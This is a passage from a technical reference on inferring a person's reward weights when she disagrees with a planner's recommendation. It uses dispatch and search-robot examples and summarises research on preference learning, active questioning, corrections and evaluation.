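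### An error by the planner

The planner may have recommended an action that was not the best one under its own weights. In that case the dispatcher hears an explanation of her priorities even though she has found a mistake by the planner.

Approximate planning makes this a real possibility. In the earlier example of sampling error, an estimated lead of 5 for the planner's action would leave about a 21 per cent chance that the dispatcher's action is better if each action had its own scenarios, and less than a 1 per cent chance if they shared them. These figures are this reference's own calculation and assume normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way. If the lead shrinks or changes sign as the search gets longer, the analyst should correct the recommendation and keep the weights unchanged.

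Searching longer or collecting more answers from people doesn't help if the planner's model of the world is wrong, for example if it overestimates how often repairer 2 succeeds. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error in reward weights learned from human comparisons. One part of the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Another part is proportional to the error in the learner's computed beliefs, and more comparisons do not reduce it. Because this is an upper limit, the actual error may be smaller.

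Records of past decisions can reveal faults in the planner's model. If sites stay broken for longer than the planner forecast, or if several dispatchers independently reject the same kind of recommendation, it makes sense to suspect the model before anyone's weights.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate the causes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't show whether a person has unusual weights or an unusual way of planning. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p, her way of planning, can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair fits her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. For every R, some p fits, because p can be the rule that produces her policy whatever the reward.

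Suppose a dispatcher splits the repairers on Monday and sends both to one site on Tuesday. The table gives five pairs that fit these choices, using made-up numbers. Each cell lists the reward for splitting, then the reward for sending both.

| Description of the dispatcher | Monday | Tuesday | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes outages and plans well | −5, −7 | −6, −4 | Highest reward |
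| Likes outages and plans perversely | 5, 7 | 6, 4 | Lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Fixed habit |
| Wants to do whatever she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward |
| Wants to avoid whatever she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward |

Watching her on Wednesday would add another column, but all five descriptions could fit it. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows her complete policy. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a machine does on her behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

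The pair in the second row also exists in the noisily rational model. Her choice probability depends on ηw·d, which stays the same if η and all the weights change sign together. Analysts exclude the reading with reversed signs by requiring η to be positive and the weights to be non-negative, which is sensible but isn't derived from her behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last three rows need only the policy and a few more instructions, so they are close to the minimum. Turning the first row into the second takes one instruction to reverse both signs, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who dislikes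 outages from someone who likes them.

A realistic description is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify the person's biases. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic description is longer but don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer had the shortest program.

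The result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

### What modest assumptions can achieve

Shah and colleagues tested that hope in simulation. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also that either the analyst knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or the person is close to optimal. A neural network that imitates planning then learned how the person plans, and the analyst used it to infer her rewards.

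The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people included an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two who overvalued immediate rewards, one who was overconfident about where a move would lead and one who was underconfident. Each was simulated with and without random noise in its choices. The network learned from 8,000 policies, and in the version with known rewards, the analyst knew the reward for 7,000 of them. The table gives the true reward earned by planning for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The middle two columns are this reference's averages of the paper's results.

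| Assumption about how the person plans | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using the network | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Noisily rational, using the network | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Near-optimal, using exact calculation | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

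Learning how people plan beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs this gain. Their conclusion holds for people without noise. For an optimal person, exact calculation reached 98.1 per cent, while the learned versions reached 86.9 and 88.5. For noisy people, however, exact calculation with the wrong assumption did much worse than learning.

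When the network started with neither known rewards nor an assumption of optimal planning, the score fell to 2.6 per cent. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and it shows that modest assumptions are essential. The study used thousands of policies and only simulated people. A planner can't learn how the dispatcher plans from one disagreement, so it has to get its assumptions from elsewhere or ask her.

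### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An analyst who suspects that a false belief caused the disagreement can treat the belief as another unknown. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer a person's reward function and her beliefs about a robot together from her ratings of its behaviour. They approximate the probability distribution over both with a simpler one because the exact calculation is too complex. In their user study, the robot's appearance gave people a biased idea of what it could do. Gong and Zhang report that their method recovered people's true preferences, while methods that assume correct beliefs could get those preferences completely wrong.

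*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers rewards in two stages. An algorithm first estimates the person's mistaken model of what their actions do, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then uses that model in place of the correct one. In the paper's simulations, this method recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while assuming that people had the correct model did not.

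Joint inference still needs assumptions beyond the choice data. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in inferring a discount factor, rewards and beliefs from choice probabilities. By their formula, a problem with three states and two actions has 22 unknowns and only three free choice probabilities (this reference's arithmetic). Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would rule out the dispatcher's confusion about the two repairers before the analysis began.

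Researchers can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about the effect of serving in different directions. They could do this because they could reasonably assume that a server wants only to win the game. They also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take.

A single choice doesn't separate beliefs from weights even in the simplest case. In the two-site example, a dispatcher with weights of (3, 1) who gives the fault a 50 per cent chance gains 1 from splitting, and so does a dispatcher with weights of (1.5, 1) who is certain of the fault. Seeing a dispatcher split therefore leaves the prior odds between these two descriptions unchanged.

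If everyone then learns that the fault is real, splitting becomes worth −2 to the dispatcher with weights of (3, 1) and stays worth 1 to the dispatcher with the other weights. With η = 2, they would split with probabilities of 1.8 and 88 per cent respectively, so seeing her split again would favour the other weights by about 49 to 1 (this reference's own calculation). Giving her the planner's information and asking again is therefore often more useful than building a more elaborate model of her first answer.

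### A check to run before estimating weights

The first steps below need only the planner and the proposal. An analyst can stop after finding that the person's action is at least as good as the planner's under the planner's own weights. The person's weights may still differ from the planner's, but this disagreement is not evidence that they do.

1. Recalculate the planner's lead at its own weights, with fresh scenarios and a longer search of both actions. If the lead disappears, correct the recommendation.
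2. Ask what she wants the action to achieve, and find that feature in d. If its entry is zero or has the wrong sign, explain the obstacle to her. The second search-and-rescue case ends here, with the battery.
3. Ask what she knew and when she knew it, then recalculate both values with that information. The first search-and-rescue case ends here, because she had seen where the target was.
4. Ask what she expects each action to do, and replace the planner's probabilities with hers. If that accounts for her choice, find out whose probabilities are right.
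5. Repeat the comparison with a shorter horizon. If her action now wins, show her the later consequences of both actions and ask whether she still prefers her own. This also gives her a chance to withdraw a slip.
6. Ask whether anything else mattered to her. If she names a feature that the planner lacks, add it before estimating any weights.
7. Estimate the weights from whatever disagreement remains, using the corrected d. If the smallest change that explains her action is still enormous, go back to step 2, because she has probably not mentioned something.

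## Testing the estimate and narrowing the weights

Once an analyst has ruled out the other causes of a disagreement, only more evidence from the person can narrow the range of her possible weights. Suppose a user of the search robot draws her path through the marked cell before the search begins, when she knows no more than the planner does. Her path still implies that she weights the cell at least 0.67 times as much as the target, but it sets no upper limit.

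The analyst can look for a limit on the ratio w₁/w₂ by offering her two plans that tie at a useful value. Suppose the first plan's expectation is 0.5 higher for the cell and 0.6 lower for the target than the second plan's. The plans tie when 0.5w₁ = 0.6w₂, or w₁/w₂ = 1.2. If she picks the first plan, her ratio is at least 1.2. If she picks the second, it is between 0.67 and 1.2. Measured by direction, the first choice leaves 71 per cent of the feasible range and the second leaves 29 per cent (this reference's own calculation).

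A new choice also tests the earlier ones. If she later gave up the cell in a situation where the plans tie at 0.5, no ratio would fit all her choices, and the analyst would have to look again for a slip or a missing feature.

Repeating the first choice might expose a slip but would not narrow the range. Many new choices would not narrow it either. Once her ratio is known to lie between 0.67 and 1.2, her choice is predictable whenever the options tie at a ratio of 0.5 or 3, so observing hundreds of such choices would not narrow the range.

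Simulations in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) show the same effect. The researchers learned linear rewards from ranked trajectories, and accuracy in new environments stopped improving after 128 trajectories. In one of the paper's examples, a driver always stops for people walking dogs, and more records from the same streets can't show whether a car should stop for a dog on its own.

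### Counting surprises

A planner that serves the same person through many tasks will sometimes misjudge what she wants. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh work out how often this has to happen. Part of the reward in each task is known, such as the reward for parallel parking. The rest reflects the person's own preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, and stays the same from task to task. A car that ignored these preferences might park well but block in other cars.

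The planner proposes a plan for each task. If the plan falls short of the best available one by more than a tolerance ε, judged by the person's own reward, the task counts as a surprise and she shows the planner what she would have done. Otherwise she says nothing. She must therefore be able to judge plans as well as demonstrate them, but Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

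Her true weights are w*, the known weights of the present task are r, and the number of features is k. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Start with every weighting whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and enclose this set in the smallest possible ellipsoid.
2. Take the centre of the ellipsoid, c, as the estimate of her weights, and propose the plan that is best under c + r.
3. If she is satisfied, keep the ellipsoid as it is.
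4. If she is surprised, compute d, the features of her plan minus those of the proposed one, and keep only the half of the ellipsoid where (w − c)·d ≥ 0.
5. Enclose that half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and return to step 2 for the next task.

(The printed algorithm leaves r out of step 2, but the proof needs it.)

Step 4 never discards the true weights. The proposed plan was best at the centre, so (c + r)·d ≤ 0. By her weights her own plan is better by more than ε, so (w* + r)·d > ε. Subtracting gives (w* − c)·d > ε, which puts w* on the side that the planner keeps. Her plan only has to beat the planner's by more than ε and need not be the best, so the argument still applies when a dispatcher has compared only two assignments (this reference's own observation).

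Each cut passes through the centre, so the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(k+1))) times the volume of the old one. With five weights, that is 92 per cent. The cuts also never remove a weighting that differs from w* by less than ε/2 on every feature, so the volume can't shrink forever. Combining these facts, the number of surprises is at most

2k(k + 1) ln(4√k/ε),

which grows roughly as k² log(k/ε). If the features of each action are scaled so that their sizes add up to at most 1, and ε is 0.1, the limit is 48 surprises for two weights and 269 for five (this reference's own calculation). It holds for any sequence of tasks, including one chosen to cause trouble, so ordinary work should usually produce fewer.

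Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some sequence of tasks causes surprises whose number grows at least as fast as k log(1/ε). In their construction, an adversary tests one weight at a time, setting each task so that the options tie in the middle of that weight's remaining range. The planner is wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that one weight. This lower bound grows with k and the upper bound with k², so a gap remains between them.

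A planner may stop surprising someone without identifying her weights. If every task is the same, for example, it can copy her first demonstration and never surprise her again. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another surprise, the estimate of every weight is within ε of the true value. But a planner that doesn't choose its tasks has no way to reach that point deliberately.

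Their basic guarantee also assumes she reveals a whole plan, with all its expected consequences. If she shows only one run, luck affects what happens, so the planner has to pool a batch of mistakes before each cut. The bound then grows roughly as k²/ε². She must also start her run from the state where the planner erred, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state.

### When the planner chooses the tasks

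A planner that can design the tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many weights there are. In Amin and colleagues' construction, each state has its own reward, and the person can stay in her current state or leave for a reference state worth zero. Adding a known bonus or penalty to a state changes when she would leave it, so her choice shows whether her own reward for that state is above or below a chosen value. Each repetition with a new value halves the range of possible rewards, as in a binary search.

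Halving a range from −1 to 1 four times leaves an error of at most 0.0625. Four demonstrations are enough for any number of states because each one shows what she would do in every state. A dispatcher who answers one question at a time would need four answers for each unknown weight, or 16 for four weights (this reference's own calculation), which is consistent with the earlier counting bound.

A planner between these extremes can change the task's known reward but not the actions or their consequences. It can still fail if the actions don't meet the earlier rank condition. Amin and colleagues measure the variety among the actions with a score called the spread. It is the k-th largest singular value of the matrix formed by subtracting the average feature vector from each action's features, and it measures how much the actions vary in the direction where they vary least. After a suitable sequence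 of tasks with n actions, the error in any weight is at most ε√((n − 1)/2) divided by the spread.

Actions A, H and C, with features (0, 5), (2, 2) and (3, 0), pass the rank condition, but they lie almost on a straight line. After scaling, their spread is 0.028, so the error bound is 36 times the tolerance. Three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have a spread of 0.577 and an error bound of 1.7 times the tolerance (this reference's own calculation). Someone designing questions should therefore choose options that differ in several unrelated ways.

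### Choosing the next question

A simple rule is to ask the question whose answer is expected to halve the feasible set. If the person answers without error, this question also provides the most expected information, because an answer provides a full bit only when both replies are equally likely.

The two rules separate when she can err. The expected information is then

H(p̄) − E[H(p(w))],

where p(w) is the probability that someone with weights w picks the first option, p̄ is its average over the current distribution, and H is the entropy in bits. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known. It is large when the options are nearly equal in value to her, so a question with higher stakes is more informative even if it ties at the same ratio. Take a dispatcher with weights of 0.4 on site 1 and 0.6 on site 2, and let η be 2. Offered one hour saved at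 site 2 for one lost at site 1, she takes the better option 60 per cent of the time. With five hours on each side, she takes it 88 per cent of the time (this reference's own calculation).

Neither rule considers what the answer is for. Suppose the search robot must now choose between a cell plan and a target plan. The cell plan adds 0.5 to the expectation for the marked cell and takes 0.5 from the expectation for the target, so the user should prefer it if the cell has more than half of her total weight. After her first path, assume that the cell's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The analyst can ask one of two questions before the robot starts. (The example and its numbers are this reference's own.)

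| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at which the options tie | 2.33 | 1.2 |
| Chance that she favours the cell | 50% | 76% |
| Expected information | 1 bit | 0.80 bits |
| Best plan if she favours the cell | Cell plan | Cell plan |
| Best plan if she favours the target | Cell plan | Target plan |
| Expected gain for this decision | 0 | 0.0066 |

Question 1 halves the range but doesn't help the robot choose a plan, because it should follow the cell plan whatever she answers. Question 2 provides less information but gives about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing her weights exactly. But the cell plan already has an expected advantage of 0.2, so a gain of 0.0066 may not justify interrupting her.

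*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into an assistant based on a language model. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, simulates her answers to a question, and estimates how much those answers would improve its action. It asks only if the estimated improvement over acting at once outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

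On a set of household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences. A competing model trained for these tasks satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking also did worse, by around six percentage points. A language model played the users, so these figures don't show how real people would react to the questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that when a user can easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often has no benefit. If a dispatcher can overrule a recommendation with one click, the planner can often learn as much by recommending its best guess and seeing whether she objects as it would by asking.

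### Asking about a neglected feature

People sometimes provide no evidence about a feature because they weren't paying attention to it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to show that she does.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that a person neglected by measuring how much each feature varies across her demonstrations. A feature that she controls should vary little. Since some features naturally vary more than others, they first simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and demonstrators who ignore it, and record the variances for both groups. They then compare the person's variances with these records to find which set of features she most probably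 neglected. The robot says that it is uncertain how to handle those features, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

When learning the weights, the robot gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. The laptop's coefficient is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones, and the reverse is true for the other features. The robot therefore doesn't treat careless handling of the laptop in the original demonstrations as evidence that the person doesn't care about it.

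In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. The four features were the distances to the laptop, the person and the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then up to five more. The robot generally recovered the reward faster with targeted requests than with requests about random features. Targeted requests helped less when the teacher had neglected the distance to the table, because demonstrations that got the other three features right already did well on that distance.

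Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In the second, it first performed the task as it had learned it, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition, and the researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. Normalized reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first performed the task (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001).

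The gain is small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study with people did not test the detection step. The researchers had also told all participants to care about all four features. Naming a feature could change what people demonstrated, and it also justified giving those demonstrations separate coefficients, so the comparison combines two differences.

A dispatch planner can't compute variance from a single proposal, so it would need another way to find neglected features. We suggest starting with the zero entries in d. If the two assignments have the same effect on site 3, the planner could offer a choice that involves site 3 before it predicts anything that depends on site 3's weight.

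### Reading several corrections together

Adding a separate condition for each correction can rule out a person's true weights if the corrections are parts of one change. Suppose a dispatcher who weights two features equally changes an assignment in two steps (this reference's own example). Moving repairer 1 changes the features by (−3, 1), and then moving repairer 2 changes them by (2, 2), for a total of (−1, 3). With her weights, the first move alone is worth −2 and both moves together are worth 2. Treating the first move as a finished proposal would require w₁ to be at most a third of w₂, which rules out her equal weights. The complete change requires only that w₁ be at most three times w₂.

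Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, tested this problem with two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries toward the wrong place. A person could push only one arm at a time, so her first push had to squeeze or stretch the bag slightly, and her second restored its shape. On its own, the first push suggests that she doesn't mind squeezing the groceries.

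Their method scores a whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate weighting. The score is

Σ αᴷ⁻ⁱ Rᵢ − γ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²,

where Rᵢ is the reward of the robot's path after correction i, αᴷ⁻ⁱ gives earlier paths less importance, ‖aᵢ‖² measures the effort of the push, and γ here sets how much effort counts. The method then compares this score with the best that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same weights. A path that squeezes the bag for a moment can therefore fit someone who cares about the bag, if no better sequence was possible.

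Nine people corrected the arms in five trials each. The researchers told them which of three weightings to pursue, and the robot had to identify it.

| How the robot read the corrections | Correct weighting identified |
|---|---|
| As one sequence | 82.2% |
| Separately | 31.1% |
| From the final path only | 53.3% |

Reading the pushes separately was no better than guessing among the three weightings, which would be right a third of the time. In an online task, 15 people steered simulated robots with the arrow keys. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. With two robots, the final path was much less informative because people could not fix everything.

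Choosing among three known candidates was easier than finding a weighting from scratch. A dispatch screen should let the dispatcher finish and confirm her changes before the planner computes d.

### Telling the person what the planner inferred

The planner can also test its estimate by telling the dispatcher, as it proposed earlier, that she seems to value site 1's penalty at 70 per cent of the planner's figure. She might agree, disagree, or realize that she had misread the penalties.

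If she disagrees, the analyst should return to the checklist of other causes. If she withdraws her proposal because she had misread the penalties, the analyst should also delete the condition the proposal placed on her weights. Otherwise the planner will keep acting on a preference she never had.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because people may accept any plausible description of themselves. It is better to test a specific consequence, for example by asking the dispatcher whether she would accept an extra hour of outage at site 1 to save an hour and a half at site 2. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose checking whether people understand a reward function by asking them to rank its features and choose actions under it. An analyst could ask a dispatcher the same questions before relying on her agreement, although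 the paper describes a planned experiment and has no results.

If she rejects the description, the planner can offer her two others and ask which is closer. Mahmud and colleagues turn this answer into another half-space. If u and v are two candidate weightings scaled to the same length, preferring u implies w·(u − v) > 0. Each answer about a random pair would halve the feasible set on average, so seven would remove about 99 per cent of it. But real candidates are not random, and a person who can't write down her own weights may also struggle to choose between two descriptions of them.

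Some researchers explain rewards to people to change how they act. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), assume that a person chooses badly because she doesn't know part of the true reward. Their robot considers each combination of parts she might know, finds the combination that best explains her actions, and tells her the missing part that would help most.

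They tested it with 26 people who solved a colour version of Sudoku alongside a robot. When someone was about to place a block that would make the puzzle impossible to solve, the robot warned one group without giving a reason and told the other which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of ten people who heard no reason failed the game, compared with two of ten who heard one. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time (this reference's calculation, using Fisher's exact test). People who heard no reason wrote that they didn't trust the warning.

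The result supports giving reasons, but it is weak evidence about inferring weights. The researchers had taught everyone the rules and tested them on small puzzles beforehand, so the explanations may have helped people think further ahead rather than supplied a reward they were missing.

In *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) compared two kinds of advice in an online study with 38 people and five tasks. One group received a step-by-step plan, and the other received a description of the rewards, such as a warning that the purple and orange cells were bad.

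| Average result | Description of rewards | Step-by-step plan | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks understood, of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Correct choices, of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |

People who heard about the rewards understood the tasks better and trusted the advice more, but they didn't choose significantly better. In an earlier study with 12 researchers, nine preferred a simplified description ("cereals") to an exact list of objects or coordinates. Both studies used hidden facts that were the same for everyone, so neither tested whether a robot could infer what a particular person was missing. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that a poor estimate of the person's reward would make the advice worse.

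### Whose weights should change

Coaching treats the planner's reward as correct, whereas the surprise-counting algorithm treats the person's as correct. Computing w·d can't show which reward is correct, because it measures only how far apart they are.

How to resolve a disagreement depends partly on where the disputed number comes from. If a contract sets the penalty at site 1 to 250 and a dispatcher remembers it as 125, she needs the correct figure, and changing the planner to match her would copy her mistake. If a robot is carrying coffee in someone's own kitchen, that person's weight on spills is right by definition. A dispatcher who knows the contract and still believes that a hospital at site 2 should come first is disputing the company's priorities. The planner should pass her disagreement to whoever sets those priorities, along with both actions and their expected consequences.

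Telling her the planner's figure and then repeating the question is a fairly good test of whether she chose differently because she forgot something. If she keeps her proposal, forgetting no longer explains her choice. But if the planner always persuades her before recording her choice, her later choices will agree with it even if the original estimate was wrong. An analyst testing the estimate should therefore record her choice before she sees any explanation.

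### Measuring success

With real people, the most direct test of the estimated weights is how well they predict choices that the analyst didn't use to fit them. Their accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, because if a dispatcher accepts nine recommendations in ten, a program that always predicts acceptance is right 90 per cent of the time without using any weights. Scoring the disagreements separately reveals more, as does testing on situations unlike those used to fit the weights. In simulations by Mahmud and colleagues, the standard methods ranked the trajectories they had learned from almost perfectly, but did much worse in new environments.

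Another measure is the loss from acting on the estimate,

w*·(μ(best action) − μ(chosen action)),

where the best action is the one she would choose by her true weights and the chosen action is the one the estimate recommends. Sanneman and Shah divide a loss of this kind by the best achievable reward, so that 1 minus the result is a score with a maximum of 1. That fails in the dispatch problem, where every reward is negative. If the best action is worth −5 and the chosen one −10, the score is 2, better than perfect. Dividing by the range between the best and worst rewards, as Merker and colleagues do in their simulations, avoids this.

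The loss depends on the true weights w*, which an analyst knows only in a simulation or when participants pursue assigned weights. In those cases the analyst can also measure how far the estimate is from w*, and should use a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the angle between the two weightings.

A more accurate estimate of the ratio can lead to a greater loss. Among actions A, H and C, H is best for any ratio from 1.5 to 2. If the true ratio is 1.6 and the estimate is 1.9, the estimate is off by 0.3, but the planner still chooses H and loses nothing. If the true ratio is 1.95 and the estimate is 2.05, the estimate is off by only 0.1, but the planner chooses C and loses 0.05 when w₂ is 1 (this reference's own calculation). The loss matters more when the estimate is used to choose actions, while the distance from the true ratio matters more when it is used to describe her priorities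 to her.

### When to stop asking

The analyst can stop when every feasible weighting recommends the same action. With a fixed continuation, checking the corners of the feasible set is again enough.

Suppose two choices by the search robot's user have put her ratio between 0.67 and 1.2. If the next two plans tie at a ratio of 1.5, every ratio in that range favours the target, so another question would be pointless even though her exact ratio is unknown. If they tie at 1, as the cell plan and the target plan did, different ratios in the range still favour different plans.

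Answering questions until the same plan is best under every remaining weighting may not be worth her time. With weights that sum to 1, she could lose at most 0.045 in reward if the robot follows the target plan, and up to 0.098 if it follows the cell plan (this reference's own calculation). If answering another question would lower her reward by more than 0.045, the robot should follow the target plan without asking. When her choices are noisy, no weighting is ever completely excluded, so the analyst can instead compare the expected gain from the next question with the burden of answering it.

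The rule applies to one decision at a time. A range of weights that was narrow enough for one task may still contain a tie between actions in the next, and then the planner has to start asking questions again. An early slip can also exclude her true weights, in which case the remaining weights may all lead to the same wrong action. The planner should continue to accept objections after it stops asking questions, because they are the best protection against this error.
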